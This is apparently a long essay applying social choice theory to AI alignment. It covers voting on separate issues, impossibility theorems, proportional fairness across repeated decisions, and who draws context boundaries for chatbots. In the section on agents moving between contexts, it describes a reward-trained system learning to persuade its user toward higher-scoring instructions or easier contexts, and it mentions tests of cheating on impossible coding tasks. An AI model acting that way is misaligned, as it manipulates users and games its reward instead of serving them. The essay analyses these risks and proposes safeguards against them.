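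A person's preferences are separable if their preference on each issue stays the same however the other issues turn out. Ana's preferences are not separable. With two yes-or-no issues, 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the packages are separable. With three issues, only 384 of 40,320 are, or about 1 percent. People don't pick their rankings at random, but there are ordinary reasons to expect nonseparable preferences in practice. In 2012, as Lang and Xia note, Californians voted on two propositions that would each raise taxes for education, and a voter could easily have wanted either one but not both.

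### Why separable preferences are not enough

Separate votes can also go wrong when everyone's preferences are separable. In *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, Benoît and Kornhauser (2009) describe a town that elects a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, with candidates A and B for each post. The numbers in the table are made up. A positive entry means the voter prefers A, and its size shows how much the post matters to them.

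| Post | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff | −3 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Judge | 1 | −3 | 1 | A |
| Fire chief | 1 | 1 | −3 | A |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The A candidate wins each post by two votes to one, and each voter gets their way on two of the three posts. But all three voters would have preferred the B candidates, because each lost the post they cared about most. In the earlier example about health advice and jokes, Ana and Ben missed a better package because the two rules weighted them differently, whereas here the same rule decides every post and gives each voter an equal vote.

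Benoît and Kornhauser prove that changing the rule would not help. Call a rule efficient if it never elects one team when everyone prefers another. Their theorem, which they published in 2010 in *Only a dictatorship is efficient*, assumes that:

- Voters have strict and separable rankings of whole teams, and any such rankings can occur.
- The rule fills each seat using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that seat, though different seats can have different rules.
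- Every seat has at least two candidates, and there are either at least three seats, or two seats of which at least one has three or more candidates.

The only efficient rule is then a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite wins every seat. Giving each seat its own dictator is not efficient, because two people might each care more about the seat the other controls.

The reason is easiest to see with three seats and two candidates for each. Under an efficient rule, at least one voter must always get their favourite for all three seats. Otherwise every voter has lost at least one seat, and if each cares most about a seat they lost, they all prefer the three losing candidates to the three winners. The winning sides in the three contests must therefore always have at least one voter in common.

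Suppose that a group G can win the first seat against everyone else, and a group H can win the second. If the people in both groups take one side on the third seat and everyone else takes the other, the people in both groups must win, or the three winning sides would have nobody in common. When H is the whole population, this shows that a group that can win one seat can win any of them. With smaller groups, it shows that the overlap of two winning groups also wins. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, this leads to a single person who can win any seat against everyone else.

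With only two seats and two candidates for each, efficiency requires only that any two winning sides share a voter. Any two majorities share a voter, so majority voting is efficient in this case if the number of voters is odd and greater than two.

The theorem about seats also applies to contexts if the same people have a stake in all of them. It then covers three separate yes-or-no questions, to which Arrow's theorem does not apply, so splitting a decision into yes-or-no questions avoids Arrow's problem but does not avoid this one.

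Deciding issues separately is still efficient for some kinds of preferences. If people care only about how many issues go their way, majority voting on each issue minimizes the total number of disagreements, so no other package can suit everyone better. Benoît and Kornhauser mention another case, in which everyone agrees on which seats matter most and nobody would give up their favourite for a more important seat to gain on less important ones. Filling each seat with the candidate ranked first by the most voters is then efficient.

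They also concede that efficiency in their sense is rarely at risk in a large electorate, since almost any team will be somebody's favourite. But a large electorate can still face a milder problem, Anscombe's paradox, which *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes as a case where the majority's choice on each issue produces a package that loses a majority vote to its exact opposite. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) gives an example with five voters and three issues. Three voters each say yes to a different issue and no to the other two, while the remaining two voters say yes to all three. Every issue passes by three to two, but the first three voters, a majority, each disagree with two of the three results.

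According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox can't occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three-quarters. To see why, suppose more than half of the voters disagree with most of the results. Those voters agree with less than half of the results, so even if the others agree with all of them, average agreement, which equals the average majority, is below three-quarters.

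### Voting on whole packages

One remedy is to let people vote on packages, but there may be too many of them. Endriss (2017), in lecture slides also called *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, considers 20 people who each name their favourite package on ten yes-or-no issues. There are 1,024 packages, and the chance that no package gets more than one vote is about 83 percent. Asking for full rankings is even less practical, since just six issues give 64 packages, which a person can rank in about 10⁸⁹ ways.

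Arrow's theorem also applies again when people vote on packages, because three yes-or-no questions become one choice among eight alternatives. If people can rank those alternatives in any way, no rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions. For example, Ana ranks the top three packages 110 > 101 > 011, Ben ranks them 101 > 011 > 110, and Cleo ranks them 011 > 110 > 101, so the majority preferences form Condorcet's cycle.

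The group could instead decide the issues one at a time and announce each result before the next vote. Lacy and Niou showed that on yes-or-no issues, this never selects a package that would lose to every other package, because the last vote is between two complete packages and the winner beats the other. In the example, suppose people always vote for the best package that is still possible. The group then avoids 111, but whoever chooses the first issue determines the result. Starting with sources gives 110, starting with the worked example gives 011, and starting with the warning gives 101.

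A partial ranking would be enough to rule out the worst package. Ana, Ben and Cleo all prefer any package with two additions to any package with one, and they all rank 000 second to last and 111 last. A rule that ranks one package above another exactly when everyone prefers it eliminates five of the eight. It leaves 110, 101 and 011 unranked against each other, and the developer can pick any of them, perhaps by lot, without choosing a package that everyone likes less than another.

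This rule is an oligarchy that includes the whole population, so everyone has a veto. Endriss and Grandi show that for many kinds of collective relation besides rankings, the only acceptable rules are oligarchies under one set of assumptions and dictatorships under slightly stronger ones. A unanimity rule settles a lot among three people who largely agree, but among a million people it may rank hardly anything. It would still reject a package that nobody could defend.

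### Conclusions that contradict their premises

Sometimes issues are connected by logic as well as by preference. In the best-known example, the discursive dilemma, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and they broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
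| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

When judges vote on each question separately, the majority's answers can contradict one another even if each judge is consistent. The same thing could happen to a panel that writes rules for a chatbot. Its members might vote separately on whether questions about fasting are medical, whether the chatbot should decline medical questions, and whether it should decline questions about fasting. Majorities could answer yes to the first two and no to the third.

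Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, compare two ways to resolve this inconsistency. Under the premise-based rule, the judges vote on the contract and the breach, and the court deduces the verdict. The court finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Under the conclusion-based rule, the judges vote only on the verdict. The court finds the defendant not liable, but it can't justify this by citing a rejected premise, because a majority accepts both. The premise-based rule is also more favourable to plaintiffs, since it leads to a finding of liability in every case where the conclusion-based rule does, and in some where the conclusion-based rule doesn't.

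Camps and colleagues propose a third method, which passes support along the logical connections, so that a conclusion receives at least as much support as the weakest of the premises that imply it. In this example two-thirds of the judges accept each premise, so "liable" also gets two-thirds. But two-thirds of the judges voted "not liable", and similar reasoning gives two-thirds support to rejecting each premise. The method always avoids contradiction, but here it leaves all three questions tied, so a court or chatbot that has to act would still need another way to decide.

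The drawback of Camps and colleagues' method is that, in general, the result on one issue can depend on people's views about the others. They compare issue-by-issue voting with IIA because in both, the collective answer to a question depends only on individual answers to that question. If the issues have no logical connections, majority voting on each one is always consistent. With some kinds of connection, no rule can combine consistency, equal treatment of people, respect for unanimity and issue-by-issue voting.

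Grandi proves that majority voting with an odd number of voters always respects a constraint if and only if the constraint breaks down into conditions that each involve at most two issues. For example, "if the chatbot names a dose, it must add a warning" is safe. To break it, one majority would have to vote for naming the dose and another against the warning. Those majorities share at least one member, whose own votes would break the constraint too. Three majorities need not share a member, so a condition on three issues that can't be split into smaller conditions can fail.

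The theorem also covers the earlier cases. Transitivity is a condition on three pairwise comparisons, which is why majorities can cycle. A limit of two additions per answer is also a condition on three issues, and the majority result of the votes 110, 101 and 011 breaks it. A limit of one addition is safe because it only rules out including both additions from any pair. A developer can therefore connect separately decided issues without contradictions by using only conditions on pairs of issues, provided that each voter's answers meet them.

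### Contexts that overlap or that nobody foresaw

A list of local rules gives no answer for a context that isn't on the list, and it may give several where contexts overlap. Suppose a pupil asks a school's chatbot about the side effects of a medicine they take before exams. The rules for schoolwork, medical advice and conversations with children might all apply, and each might rank the possible replies differently.

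Combining the rankings from separate contexts is another aggregation problem, with the contexts as voters. If the rules for three contexts rank replies a, b and c as abc, bca and cab, majority voting across the contexts produces a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Arrow's theorem applies again if the method must handle any combination of local rankings and always return a full ranking.

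One solution is a fixed order of priority, such as always following the medical rule where it applies. Formally, the medical context is then a dictator, so the method can meet the other four conditions. This is less objectionable than a human dictator, because a context has no interests of its own and the medical rule may be a fair compromise. But someone has to choose the order, and the people whose views shaped the medical rule gain influence over conversations that are only partly medical.

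A system also has to work out which context it is in, and people may disagree about this as much as about the reply. Classifying a question about fasting as medicine, religion or diet can determine how the chatbot answers. If people vote separately on the classification, the chatbot can end up giving a reply that most of them oppose, as in the example of the panel.

### How much data separate contexts need

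More contexts also require more data. Qiu considers a rule that scores each possible social ranking by how well it fits a random sample of people's rankings, and picks the combination with the highest average score. For M issues with N outcomes each, a sufficient sample size is

(k / e²) × (M × N × log N + log(1/d))

Here k is an unspecified constant. With a sample of this size, the chosen combination scores within 2e of the best one with probability at least 1 − d. When there are already many issues, doubling their number roughly doubles the required sample. The sample triples if the number of outcomes rises from four to eight, and quadruples if the permitted error e is halved. A smaller sample might be enough, since this is an upper bound on the data needed.

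The guarantee applies to the average over all issues, weighted by how often each appears in the sample, so rare contexts have less protection than common ones. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and e is 0.01, an issue that makes up 1 percent of the sample could get the worst possible ranking without breaking the guarantee.

Connections between issues can reduce the data needed. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu's bound depends on the VC dimension of the permitted combinations of answers, which is the largest number of issues on which those combinations include every possible pattern. If a chatbot can separately answer or decline each of 1,000 questions, the dimension is 1,000. If the developer instead lists the questions from least to most risky, and the only choice is a cutoff above which the chatbot declines, the dimension is 1, because the chatbot can never decline a question and answer a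 riskier one. When e and d are both 0.05, the sufficient sample is about 2,000 times smaller with the cutoff than with separate decisions.

A cutoff also determines how to handle a new question, once someone has placed it on the list. When contexts are wholly separate, votes on other questions have no bearing on the new one. The possible prompts for a chatbot are practically unlimited, and the bound gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many unconnected issues.

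The cutoff need not bring back Arrow's impossibility either. Cutoffs lie on a line, so people's preferences over them may well be single-peaked, in which case the median of their favourite cutoffs is a natural choice. This fits Qiu's impossibility theorems, in which connections between issues can remove the impossibility as well as cause it. But using a cutoff reduces flexibility. If most people want the chatbot to discuss a risky subject openly but decline a milder one, no cutoff can do that, and the bound is only relative to the best available cutoff.

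### Whether training carries over to other contexts

In practice, developers rely on a model to generalize from the contexts in its training data, although Tan and colleagues doubt that reward learning is suitable beyond narrow tasks. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) found a related problem when they trained reward models on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities. One version received only the conversation, while another also received details such as the community's name and the time of posting. The version with the extra details was better at predicting which comments people would reward, but language models trained with the conversation-only version did better on the final tests.

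Scott and Roberts had suspected that such details would let a reward model rely on shortcuts that work only on Reddit. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. Still, it shows that a reward model's accuracy in its own context poorly predicts its usefulness in other contexts.

Other recent results are more encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. The model also improved on tests unrelated to health. Its score rose from 94.0 to 98.3 percent on alignment questions and improved by 26.4 percentage points on a test of cheating in impossible coding tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that training a model to respect a total allowance also made it more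 likely to respect per-account allowances, which it had not seen in training.

Transfer between contexts can also work better in one direction than the other. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training with a program that checks answers improved open-ended conversation much less, whatever the prompts. Standards learned in a narrow context may therefore transfer poorly to a broad one, even if the reverse works well.

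The successful cases mostly involve standards that few people dispute, such as not cheating and not exceeding one's permissions. They offer little evidence that a compromise between groups over political jokes would also work for their disagreement about medical advice. Where groups disagree, transfer may even be unwelcome, because the contexts are not separate if training on one community's preferences changes how the model treats everyone else. Local aggregation works best if shared standards carry over to other contexts and contested ones apply only where they were decided, and nobody has shown that current training reliably does both.

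### Agents that move between contexts

A system that acts in several contexts can also make inconsistent trade-offs. Suppose one person's assistant will spend up to $50 to save them an hour when it books travel, but only $10 when it arranges household jobs. It pays $40 more for a flight that is an hour shorter, but refuses to pay $20 more for a repair service that would save them an hour. Choosing the slower flight and the faster repair service would take the same total time and save the person $20. This inconsistency arises even though each decision follows the rule for its context and there is no disagreement between people.

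This is a mistake only if an hour is worth the same to the person in both contexts. They may hate long flights but not mind waiting at home for a repair. In that case the two prices reflect a real difference, and a common price would serve them worse. The assistant needs a common price only where the person considers the gains interchangeable.

A more serious problem arises when a system can affect which context it will be in. In the earlier example from Tan and colleagues, a system could earn at most 10 points a day under one instruction and 6 under another, so it gained by persuading its user to give the first. The direction of this incentive can be an accident of training. Adding 10 points to every score under the second instruction would fit the annotators' judgments equally well, but the best scores would then be 10 and 16, and the system would gain by persuading its user to give the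 second.

Developers could try to remove the incentive by subtracting the best available score in each context, so that perfect performance always scores zero. This works only if the system expects to perform perfectly. If it expects to fall one point short in the first context and three points short in the second, it still gains by steering towards the first, and so learns to seek easier contexts.

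Users can also influence which context the system applies. If a chatbot gives doctors more detailed answers about drugs, other users have a reason to claim to be doctors. A system that identifies its own context could have a similar incentive to choose whichever description makes its preferred action score well. One precaution is to have a separate component identify the context, and to train that component on whether it identifies the context correctly, not on how well the resulting reply scores.

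Many systems don't need a ranking across contexts. For example, a translation program doesn't need one if it handles one document at a time and can't affect which document comes next. A more capable system could follow Tan and colleagues' suggestion and compare two courses of action only if they involve the same contexts at the same times.

Such a system would have no reason to steer its user, but it would also have no reason to prevent a bad situation. Suppose a cooking assistant could mention that a pan is hot. If it says nothing, the user may burn a hand and then ask about first aid. Speaking up and staying silent lead to different contexts, so the assistant has no preference between them.

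A sensible rule for cooking advice would tell the assistant to warn people about hot pans. This local rule relies on a comparison between contexts, because it assumes that a conversation about dessert is better than one about burns. Almost everyone agrees with that comparison, so a partial ranking based on unanimity could supply it without the difficulties of a complete ranking. But a partial ranking could not tell an assistant whether to encourage a worried user to see a doctor or to manage alone if people disagree about which of those situations is better.

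## What is lost in fairness when contexts are decided separately

Deciding questions separately can produce unfairness that appears only when we look at the results together. Suppose ten people share an assistant and settle ten questions about its behaviour by separate majority votes. The same six people agree on every question and the other four always want the opposite, so the six win all ten votes. Each vote counts everyone equally, and majority rule meets all of May's conditions on each question, so the four can't point to a vote that went wrong. The result is also efficient, since any change would make the six worse off.

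Looking across contexts makes fairness possible but doesn't guarantee it. A rule that considers all ten questions together could give the majority six of them and the minority four. But if the rule maximizes the total number of times people get their way, the six win every question again, for a total of 60. Giving the minority four questions lowers the total to 6 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 52.

We could still decide each question separately but make the result fairer by drawing one person at random each time and doing what they want. The four would then win four questions on average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* discusses this method, known as random dictatorship, which gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly. But the four would still have about one chance in six of winning two questions or fewer. The method also doesn't account for how much people care,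 so total welfare can be a tiny fraction of what was possible.

### Guarantees for individuals

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) starts with a couple choosing a restaurant and then a film. Alice wants Italian food and Bob wants Indian, but Bob may accept Italian if he can pick the film. In the paper's model, each person has a utility for every option on every issue, and these utilities add up across issues. A person's proportional share is the total utility they would get if they decided every issue alone, divided by the number of people.

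No rule can always give everyone this share. If two people disagree about a single issue, one of them gets nothing. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose three weaker guarantees:

- Proportionality up to one issue: each person would reach their proportional share if they could change the result on one issue.
- Round robin share: each person gets at least what they could secure by going last when people take turns deciding an issue of their choice, assuming that the others' decisions are worth nothing to them.
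- Pessimistic proportional share: each person gets at least the value of deciding an equal number of issues, even if these are the ones they care about least.

In one of the paper's examples, Ana cares equally about eight issues, while Ben cares equally about only four of them. If each issue someone cares about is worth 1 point to them, Ana's proportional share is 4 and Ben's is 2. If Ana gets her way on everything, Ben gets 0. This meets the pessimistic guarantee, because Ben's four least important issues are worth nothing to him. It fails the other two guarantees, because his round robin share is 2 and changing one issue would give him only 1, which is still below his proportional share. If Ben instead decides the four issues he cares about and Ana decides the rest, each gets 4.

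Taking turns meets all three guarantees but can miss good compromises. Suppose Ana and Ben face two issues, each with three options: one worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, one worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and a compromise worth 2/3 to both. Taking turns gives each person a total of 1, while compromising on both issues gives each 4/3. Two other rules avoid this problem. The leximin rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. The maximum Nash welfare rule maximizes the product of people's utilities.

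| Rule | Efficient? | Proportional up to one issue? | Round robin share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin, with suitably scaled utilities | Yes | At least half | Yes |
| Maximum Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | At least 1/n, for n people |

The product has an advantage when people's utilities have no common unit, because doubling all of Ana's utilities doubles every product and leaves the best outcome unchanged. But Ana must be able to add her own gains across contexts, and Tan and colleagues doubt that people always can.

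In the example with ten people, if the minority wins k questions, the product is (10 − k)⁶ × k⁴, which is largest when k is 4. Leximin gives the minority five questions, and would do so even if the minority were one person. But the guarantees entitle the four people to very little. Each person's proportional share is one question, and because the four agree, a single win satisfies all of them. Proportionality up to one issue holds even if they win nothing. Because these guarantees apply to individuals, a larger group isn't entitled to more wins.

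### Guarantees for groups

Later work ties the guarantee to a group's size. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies repeated decisions in which people mark each option as acceptable or not. If 40 percent of people share an acceptable option in every round, at least one of them must approve at least 40 percent of the decisions. A stronger condition also covers groups that agree only some of the time. If the same 40 percent agree in only half of the rounds, the guarantee is 20 percent of all decisions. Neither condition requires anyone to identify the groups in advance.

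The Method of Equal Shares gives each person the same budget of imaginary money. Each decision has a price, which the supporters of the winning option split equally, and the method picks the option that costs its supporters least per person. In our example, each person has a budget of 1 and each decision costs 1. The six people in the majority each pay one-sixth for each of the first six decisions, which uses up their budgets. The four in the minority then each pay a quarter for each of the last four. The minority gets its share of the decisions, but only at the end, which puts it at a disadvantage if the important questions come first.

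This method requires the number of decisions in advance. Proportional Approval Voting requires both that number and everyone's preferences in advance. It credits each person with 1 for the first decision they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, then maximizes the total. A fourth win for the minority adds 4 × 1/4 = 1, while a seventh win for the majority would add 6 × 1/7, or about 0.86, so the split is again six to four. A third method, Sequential Phragmén, works round by round and doesn't require the number of rounds in advance, but its guarantees for groups are weaker.

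A simpler idea is to give more weight to people who have lost before. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) illustrates such rules with friends who choose an outing every week. Suppose six people always disagree with four others, and each vote counts as 1 plus the voter's number of past losses. The majority wins the first question by 6 to 4, the minority wins the second by 8 to 6, and after ten questions the minority has won four, which matches its share of the voters. But the rule isn't proportional with three groups. If groups of 50, 30 and 20 percent always want different things, it eventually gives them about 61, 35 and 3 percent of the decisions. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) confirms that few of these simple weighting rules are proportional.

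*Perpetual Voting* also describes a condition requiring that unanimous decisions not affect any others. This matters for a chatbot because most of its users agree about most of its behaviour. Without the condition, a developer could tell a minority that it had already received its share because the chatbot does things everyone wants, such as correct arithmetic.

All these rules need a record of whose preferred option won each vote, but some people will miss some votes. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates that vote on behalf of absent voters, which helps only if the delegates predict minority views well.

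People can also manipulate these rules. Under the Method of Equal Shares, one of the six could save money for later decisions by pretending to dislike a popular option and letting the other five pay for it. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule in their setting can prevent all manipulation, whereas separate majority votes between two options prevent it if preferences are separable. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) reports that a weaker form of protection is always possible when decisions arrive one at a time.

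### What proportionality costs

*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) measures how much total approval voters give up for proportionality. Under the weakest guarantee, any group that is large enough and agrees often enough gets a single decision, and the share of approval lost approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. Under stronger guarantees, the loss can persist over many rounds. To see why, suppose ten people out of 100 always agree and the other 90 each want something different. The table counts one approval for each person who likes a decision.

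| Rule | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular option every time | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| At least one decision for each person | 190 | 9,190 |
| Decisions in proportion to numbers | 190 | 1,900 |

The totals in the first row are high because the same ten people are pleased every time, so they are a weak argument against proportionality. In practice, proportionality may also lower total satisfaction much less than it does here. Chandak and colleagues applied their methods to ballots from US elections in 2020 and 2022, where people voted on many offices and proposals at once. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing each winner separately, and average satisfaction barely fell.

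Proportionality suits some contexts better than others. If 40 percent of users prefer a style of humour, it would be reasonable to use it in 40 percent of jokes, but not to let those users decide 40 percent of answers about drug doses if they were wrong about the doses. Somebody therefore has to choose which questions to count together when judging whether each group gets its share.

### Where the boundaries fall

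Separate decisions also depend on who votes with whom. Suppose nine people in three groups choose between A and B.

| Group | For A | For B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | B |
| Everyone together | 4 | 5 | B |

If each group casts one vote on a single decision, A wins even though a majority prefers B. Gerrymandering works this way. Whoever draws the boundaries gives one side narrow wins and packs its opponents into a few districts.

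The case for separation is stronger if each group's decision applies only to that group. Seven of the nine people then get what they voted for, compared with five if everyone gets B. But the boundaries still determine who loses. If three supporters of A formed one group and the fourth joined two supporters of B, eight people would get what they voted for and only the fourth supporter of A would lose.

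The groups in this example disagree, but when separate groups make the same choice, one might hope that merging them will not change it. In 1974, the mathematician Peyton Young stated this as a condition known as reinforcement, which requires that if two separate groups use the same rule and some options win in both, exactly those options win when the groups vote together. Majority rule satisfies it with two options, because two majorities for A add up to a majority for A. The Borda count satisfies it with any number of options, because the groups' points add up.

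With three or more options, reinforcement conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner when there is one. Here is an example with nine people.

| Group | Rankings | Pairwise results |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | two abc, two bca, two cab | a beats b 4–2, b beats c 4–2, c beats a 4–2 |
| Three people | two bac, one abc | b beats a 2–1, b beats c 3–0, a beats c 3–0 |
| All nine | | a beats b 5–4, a beats c 5–4, b beats c 7–2 |

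The six people form a cycle, so the rule may choose any of the three options. Suppose it chooses b. The other group also chooses b, its Condorcet winner. But when all nine vote, a beats both rivals, so the rule must choose a. If it had chosen a or c from the cycle, we could relabel the second group's options and get the same problem. The reversal happens because a clearly beat b among the six and lost only to c, and the second group's votes reverse that loss.

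The Borda count gives b 11 points, a 10 and c 6, so it keeps b, the option both groups chose, although five of the nine people prefer a to b. Neither a nor b is plainly the wrong choice, but choosing the option both groups chose can mean overruling a majority of their members.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, reconcile the two ideas by applying reinforcement to whole rankings instead of winners. Adding neutrality and a Pareto condition leaves only Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. In the example, the rule gives a tie between abc, bca and cab for the six people, and bac for the other three. The groups have no winning ranking in common, so the revised condition doesn't restrict the result when they merge. People who care only about the winner may still wonder why a wins after the merger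 when both groups could accept b.

### Who draws contexts for an AI system

Developers draw some boundaries between contexts when they divide their products, businesses draw others when they build apps on a model, and software can draw them by classifying each request. Researchers often use groups that already exist. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) aims to build reward models for particular countries' points of view, and *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses Reddit communities.

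Existing groups have minorities of their own. Lin and Wei use a language model to summarize each community's values from its 50 most upvoted posts. Members whose posts rarely get upvotes hardly affect the summary, even if there are many of them. A national model can likewise give little weight to a region or a religious minority, which may have had more influence in a larger pool that included its allies abroad.

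Users can't contest context boundaries they don't know about, so a developer should at least publish them. It could also recompute its results under other plausible boundaries and report which decisions change. Fixing the boundaries before collecting preferences would make it harder to pick ones that produce a desired result. Users could also be given the right to challenge the context a system assigns them. Letting people choose their own context works well for a comedy app, but less well for a chatbot that a school requires its pupils to use.

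Setting the boundaries between contexts is like choosing which options people can vote on, and this power is easy to overlook because it comes before any vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* raises a similar problem about weights and limits on harm, which "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but leaves open who should set them.

### Like cases and different answers

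Two people who ask the same question in different contexts may get different answers. This is fair if the contexts differ in a way that matters to the question. A doctor and a patient may need different explanations of a drug, but its maximum safe dose shouldn't depend on which party the patient votes for.

Personalized models can fail this test. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that one model answered 54 percent of objective questions correctly when given the persona of a Trump supporter and 62 percent when given that of an Obama supporter. The paper's method treats each social group as a separate agent in training. It rewards correct answers and a suitable style, and penalizes differences between a group's accuracy and the average across groups. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced the gaps between groups and improved accuracy and personalization.

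The penalty compares contexts with one another, so training can no longer treat each group separately. If only one group gets a correct answer, that group is far from the average, and with a large enough penalty, a model would score better by giving every group the wrong answer.

Fair treatment can also require consistency between similar questions. Qiu's jury refused to punish a smaller burglary more harshly than a larger one. A chatbot could likewise be too strict about a minor risk in one context and relaxed about a serious risk in another, even if both rules won a fair vote. Someone has to compare the two contexts to notice the problem.

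### Unequal influence

A context may also give some people more say than others. Weighted voting violates anonymity, but there can be good reasons for it. One comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as an argument for majority rule on questions of fact. If three people each have a 60 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 64.8 percent of the time. As the group grows, that chance approaches 100 percent. But if one of the three is instead an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79.2 percent of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide.

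This argument doesn't apply when people disagree about values, because there may be no correct answer that an expert is more likely to find. The usual argument for unequal weights is then that some people have more at stake. For example, residents of a care home should probably have more say over its chatbot than people who visit once a year. The moral graph gives people with relevant experience extra influence less directly, by letting their values rise in its ranking.

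Influence that is fair in each context can still be unfair overall. Suppose ten people vote in ten contexts, and in each context two of them count as experts and get three votes, while everyone else gets one. If everyone is an expert twice, each person has 14 votes across the ten contexts. If the same two people are the experts every time, together they hold 6 of the 14 votes in every context. Each local rule is the same in both cases, so the difference appears only when votes are counted across contexts.

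Training can give some annotators more influence than others without anyone choosing this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that, under its assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person's welfare as answering each query by asking a randomly chosen annotator. Annotators who label more examples of one kind of query therefore have more influence over how the model answers it. Mishra notes that about half of OpenAI's annotators in one reported group were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because of labour costs, so a different labour market could have given other people that influence.

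### When each context belongs to one person

In the limiting case of local aggregation, each context is one person's private business, and that person decides it alone. This seems to avoid lasting minorities, because nobody can be outvoted on their own affairs. However, it can conflict with weak Pareto, as in Sen's 1970 result, mentioned earlier.

Sen's example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants someone to read it, and would rather make Prude read it than read it himself.

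| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

If Prude decides whether he reads the book, "nobody reads" must rank above "Prude reads". If Lewd decides whether he reads it, "Lewd reads" must rank above "nobody reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by weak Pareto "Prude reads" must rank above "Lewd reads". Each option ranks below another, so none is acceptable. If the two men simply make their own choices, Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

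The same conflict can arise over things other than the book. Suppose one person has the final say between x and y, and another has it between z and w. From best to worst, the first ranks the options w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second's puts z above w. Both people prefer w to x and y to z, so respecting their rights and their shared preferences creates a cycle through all four options. The proof assumes an unrestricted domain but not IIA, and it doesn't require society to have a transitive ranking.

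Mishra's version for AI concerns what a shared model should state about a political party, which isn't a private matter for any one annotator. Two users with their own settings for crude jokes would be a closer parallel. If one user is mainly upset that the other hears such jokes, and the other mainly wants to shock the first, letting each choose their own setting can leave both less happy than if they swapped settings.

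The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights shouldn't be part of a social ranking. People exercise their rights first, and collective choice covers only what remains. This keeps private decisions private, but it doesn't remove the inefficiency. Lewd reads the book, and society doesn't intervene even though both men would prefer a different outcome.

Allan Gibbard suggested instead that people can waive their rights. Prude can see that if he refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less, so he has a reason to waive his right to refuse. The two men could also make a contract to the same effect. Sen objected that such a contract would be hard to enforce without intruding on the private life the rights were supposed to protect, because someone would have to check that Prude was really reading.

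Sen's preferred reply was to limit weak Pareto. Lewd may want Prude to read the book and still think this wish shouldn't count, because what Prude reads is none of his business. This is the most convincing reply for chatbot settings that affect only their user. Developers would give no weight to preferences about other people's private conversations, even when those preferences are unanimous. The reply is less convincing when the output leaves the conversation, as when someone asks for a fake photograph of a neighbour. The neighbour's objection is about their own life, and the request isn't a private matter.

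### Minorities in pooled and group-specific models

Pooling isn't necessarily fair either. Chandak and colleagues tested it on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. They trained a preference model for each of 197 countries and one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. In 84 percent of 100 generated decisions on which the countries disagreed, the combined model made the same choice as a simple count of the countries' votes. The largest bloc still tended to win, even though every country was sampled equally. Every proportional rule they tried spread satisfaction more evenly. On dilemmas drawn at random, however, the countries mostly agreed, so the benefit is limited to contested cases.

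*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* found a similar problem among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Under standard pooled training, some of them did worse than if the model had picked replies at random, and the same was true when the model maximized total welfare. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare removed this harm but lowered average welfare. The minimum applies to a person's total over all queries, so it protects minorities by combining welfare across contexts.

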